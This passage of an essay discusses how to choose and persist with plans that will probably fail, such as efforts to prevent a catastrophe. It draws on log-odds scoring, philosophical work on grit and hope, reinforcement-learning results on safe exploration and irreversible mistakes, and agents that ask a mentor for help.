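If she knows exactly how each act would affect her chances, the new goal also leads to the same choices, because the act with the higher chance of survival also has the higher log-odds. The goal is less useful for deciding how hard to work, because one bit adds about 17 percentage points to a 50% chance of survival but only about one point to a 1% chance. Yudkowsky allows for this. He wrote that he worked hardest, and burned himself out to some degree, when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%,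 and that he was now trying a little less hard.

The post warns that a changed goal may require different acts from the original, and under uncertainty this does happen. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and a risky project is equally likely to lower it to 0.1% or raise it to 3%. The project raises the average chance to 1.55%, so it is worth doing. But failure would lower the log-odds by 3.3 bits and success would raise them by only 1.6, so the expected log-odds fall by about 0.86 bits. Someone maximising expected log-odds would therefore refuse the project, just as they would refuse a certain fall to about 0.55%.

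When the odds are good, she would make the opposite mistake. Starting from 99%, an even gamble between 97% and 99.9% lowers the average to 98.45% but raises the expected log-odds by the same 0.86 bits. She would also refuse any project with even a one-in-a-billion chance of reducing the odds to exactly zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

She can avoid this by averaging the probabilities first and then converting the result into bits. The risky project's average is 1.55%, which is 0.64 bits above 1%. This method fits Yudkowsky's definition, which uses humanity's overall odds of survival. The mistake is to score each possible result separately and then average the scores, which is tempting for anyone who thinks of dignity as points to collect.

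### Persisting after failures

Our searcher should continue until she has failed five times, but she may well feel like giving up after two. In *Grit*, Morton and Paul (2019) argue that people often abandon difficult goals because they lose confidence, and that willpower is only part of what keeps others going. People who persist also respond differently to evidence that they may fail.

Morton and Paul think this can be reasonable. The evidence seldom settles exactly how likely a long and difficult project is to succeed, so reasonable people can differ about how much evidence they need before changing their minds. Someone who has committed herself to a goal may use a reasonable standard that protects her from despairing too soon. A student who hasn't chosen a subject might rule out English after one disastrous paper, but once she has committed herself to physics, she should need more than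 one bad exam to conclude that she can't do it.

She responds to the exam by changing how she studies, keeping count of her setbacks, and sharply lowering her expectations if the setbacks mount up. Her commitment doesn't erase old evidence either. In Morton and Paul's example, an adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes and always failed can't reasonably expect to become a world-class runner just because she has resolved to be one.

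In the search example, a planner who starts out 50% confident that a better plan is within reach should stop after five failures. At 40% she should stop after four, and at 60% after seven. If her initial evidence allows any of these figures, she could reasonably keep searching until she has failed seven times. But to justify a twentieth search, she would need to have started out about 96% confident.

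Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, objects that Morton and Paul allow for grit only in response to evidence that people consider after they commit, so the less someone has thought about a project beforehand, the more stubborn she may be later. The objection is a good one in the search example, because a planner who has carefully settled on 50% can't start reasoning as if the figure were 60% once she has begun.

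Marušić thinks grit is reasonable only to the extent that success is up to the person. He compares a graduate student who keeps submitting papers to a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine, and supposes their odds are similar. The student's efforts affect whether the journal accepts her paper, but the gambler can only put in another coin. Marušić adds that gritty people respond creatively to failure instead of just repeating what they did. A planner can apply this to each failed attempt. If she has learned something she can change, her next attempt may have better odds, but if she hasn't, she is closer to the gambler.

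Neither account is much help to someone who has given her plan a 2% chance from the start, since she has little confidence to protect. Rioux (2021), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, describes a kind of persistence that doesn't require confidence. Two novelists who are equally capable of self-control have each had six rejections. They want success equally and agree that it is unlikely, but one gives up and the other continues. Rioux suggests that the one who continues is hopeful, and that she pays more attention to how good success would be and so gives more weight to very good outcomes.

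She models this with Buchak's theory, but with a risk function that favours gambles. Suppose a published novel is worth 100, an ordinary job is worth 10, and the novelist has a 4% chance of publication. The expected utility of writing is 4, so he should take the job. But if he weights a probability p as √p, his 4% chance counts as 20% and writing is worth 20, so he should carry on.

A hopeful attitude to risk may explain why a person would give up a comfortable career for a small chance of preventing a catastrophe. It makes no difference when she is choosing between plans only by their chance of survival, because a 3% chance is better than a 2% chance whether she is cautious or hopeful. And if Buchak is right that we should be cautious on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, a planner's hopefulness can justify taking risks for herself but not gambling with their lives.

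Morton and Paul also warn that grit may not suit people for whom failure would be catastrophic. They cite advisers who suggested that students struggling with organic chemistry at Princeton drop the course and take it again later or elsewhere. Some students stayed past the deadline for dropping it and got low grades that hurt their chances of getting into medical school, the goal the course was supposed to serve. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe can make the same mistake by clinging to a particular plan when she only needs to stay committed to the aim.

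### When a mistake may be final

Unlike the novelist, who can send his book to a seventh publisher, a planner may not survive her first failure. Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to act well from the rewards it receives, and researchers in the field have worked out fairly precisely when trial and error is safe.

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, analyse an agent that has a finite list of hypotheses about its environment. In the simplest version, chance plays no part and one of the hypotheses is true. The agent works as follows:

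1. It finds the hypothesis under which it could get the most reward, and the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. It follows that policy until an observation contradicts the hypothesis.
3. It deletes every hypothesis that its observations contradict and returns to the first step.

An agent like this eventually acts as well as possible, given what has happened so far. The list is finite, so at some point the agent stops deleting hypotheses. From then on it receives the reward that its chosen hypothesis predicts, and no plan would earn more under any remaining hypothesis, including the true one. Acting on an optimistic hypothesis therefore either earns the predicted reward or produces an observation that rules the hypothesis out. Arnold's players behaved much like this agent, and because they could restart the level, their wrong guesses did little harm.

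The guarantee depends heavily on the words "given what has happened so far". In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) point out that an agent that destroys itself acts optimally from then on, because it can do nothing better. The guarantee is most meaningful where the agent can always recover from its mistakes.

Sunehag and Hutter suggest that in other environments an agent could start as a pessimist, ruling out every act that would lead to disaster under any of its hypotheses, and then choose optimistically among the rest. The agent would miss any good results that it could reach only through the acts it has ruled out. It may also have no acts left. Suppose one of two acts leads to permanent heaven and the other to permanent hell, and the agent can't tell which is which. The pessimist would rule out both. Sunehag and Hutter accept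 that no agent can guarantee a good outcome in every environment.

Too much pessimism can be just as permanent. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and maximises its expected reward. They showed that AIXI will stick to almost any routine if its starting probabilities, by bad luck, imply that departing from the routine would probably bring zero reward for ever.

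In one version, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent gives a 95% probability to an environment where any departure from its routine leads to hell. A departure can be worth at most about 0.048, so the agent keeps to its routine as long as the routine is worth more than 0.05. It never learns whether hell is real, because its observations while following the routine are the same either way. It may try something else only when the routine's prospects fall below the threshold, since it then has little to lose. The planner with a 2% fallback was in a similar position when she considered a dangerous search.

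People can trap themselves in the same way. Someone who believes that every attempt to prevent a catastrophe will make it worse, and so never tries, won't learn from her own experience if she is wrong. But she may be right, and the agent in Leike and Hutter's example would be foolish to risk hell to find out whether it exists. She needs evidence she can get without taking the risk, such as the results of other people's attempts or a small-scale trial.

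More exploration alone doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as one remedy for AIXI's failure to learn. An agent using it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved that such an agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks to zero, but they had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows the danger when mistakes can be permanent. An agent guaranteed to become optimal in any environment has to keep trying everything, so it will eventually destroy itself unless something makes that impossible.

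### Asking someone who knows

People rarely have to learn by trial and error alone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) adds a mentor to the problem. In each round, the agent either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Its payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and it tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

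The product matters because small risks accumulate. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe in each round has only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds. Standard methods aim to make the average mistake per round approach zero, but that is not enough here. Plaut and colleagues require the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero.

Their first result is that, in general, an agent must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. They then prove that the extra risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both fall towards zero under two conditions. An action that the mentor recommends in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations, and the mentor's way of acting must be simple enough for an agent to learn in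 a setting where mistakes are harmless.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic method as acting on what you have learned when the situation is close to one you have asked about, and asking again when it isn't. A planner can similarly experiment freely where she could undo the damage, rely on her experience in familiar situations, and consult someone before doing anything both unfamiliar and irreversible.

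Mentors can give only limited help, because nobody has experience of preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. But someone may be familiar with parts of the problem. For example, a group negotiating a treaty on a new technology can ask people who have negotiated arms treaties how governments cheat, even though none of them has dealt with the technology.

### Working habits

These results support a few habits for people whose present plan will probably fail. The first is to list the assumptions behind the plan and give each one a probability. Suppose a plan needs three independent assumptions to hold, with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 30%, so its overall chance is 21.6%. Removing the need for the 30% assumption would raise that chance to 72%, but removing the need for the 90% one would raise it only to 24%. Without the list, the planner may spend her time on the 90% assumption because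 it is the one she knows best.

She should then ask what she would do if each assumption were false. Arnold is more hopeful about researchers who practise this, including those who can grieve for assumptions that proved to be illusions. Even a poor contingency plan can be worth having. If the 30% assumption fails, which happens 70% of the time, a second plan that works one time in ten adds 7 percentage points to her overall chance of success. Already knowing what she will do next may also make it easier for her to notice that an assumption is failing.

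Working backwards from success helps a planner avoid easy tasks that lead nowhere. Arnold often found that the easiest puzzle pieces to move had nothing to do with the solution. In other games he would improve his position by 10 units at a time, only to reach a stage where he needed 100. If he had worked backwards from that stage, he would have seen that he needed a different approach. Drexler's participants also reason backwards. A planner who does this should look for more than one route to success, or she will end up defending the first one she thought of.

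She should also keep some resources in reserve. Suppose that spending the last fifth of her budget would raise her present plan's chance of success from 1.8% to 2%. If there is a 10% chance of an unexpected opening in which the same money would add 5 percentage points, keeping it is worth half a point on average, more than twice the 0.2 points she would gain by spending it now. Skilled people can be a reserve too. When MIRI had an opening in 2023, it needed people who could explain its views in public. But if the catastrophe is close, an opening may not come in time, and she should spend more of her reserves on the plan she has.

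Finally, the searcher should decide before she starts that she will stop after five failures, just as the rescuers set their two o'clock limit. She should allow for some exceptions, since the number five depends on estimates she may have to revise. Morton and Paul cite Bratman's view that people should reconsider their plans from time to time when the stakes are high and they have a chance to think calmly without giving up much.

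The condition should also specify what she is stopping. After five failures, she has reason to end this search, but she may still have reason to look elsewhere, and she hasn't learned anything that counts against the fallback plan. If nowhere else is worth searching, she can put the time and money for a sixth search into the plan with the 2% chance.
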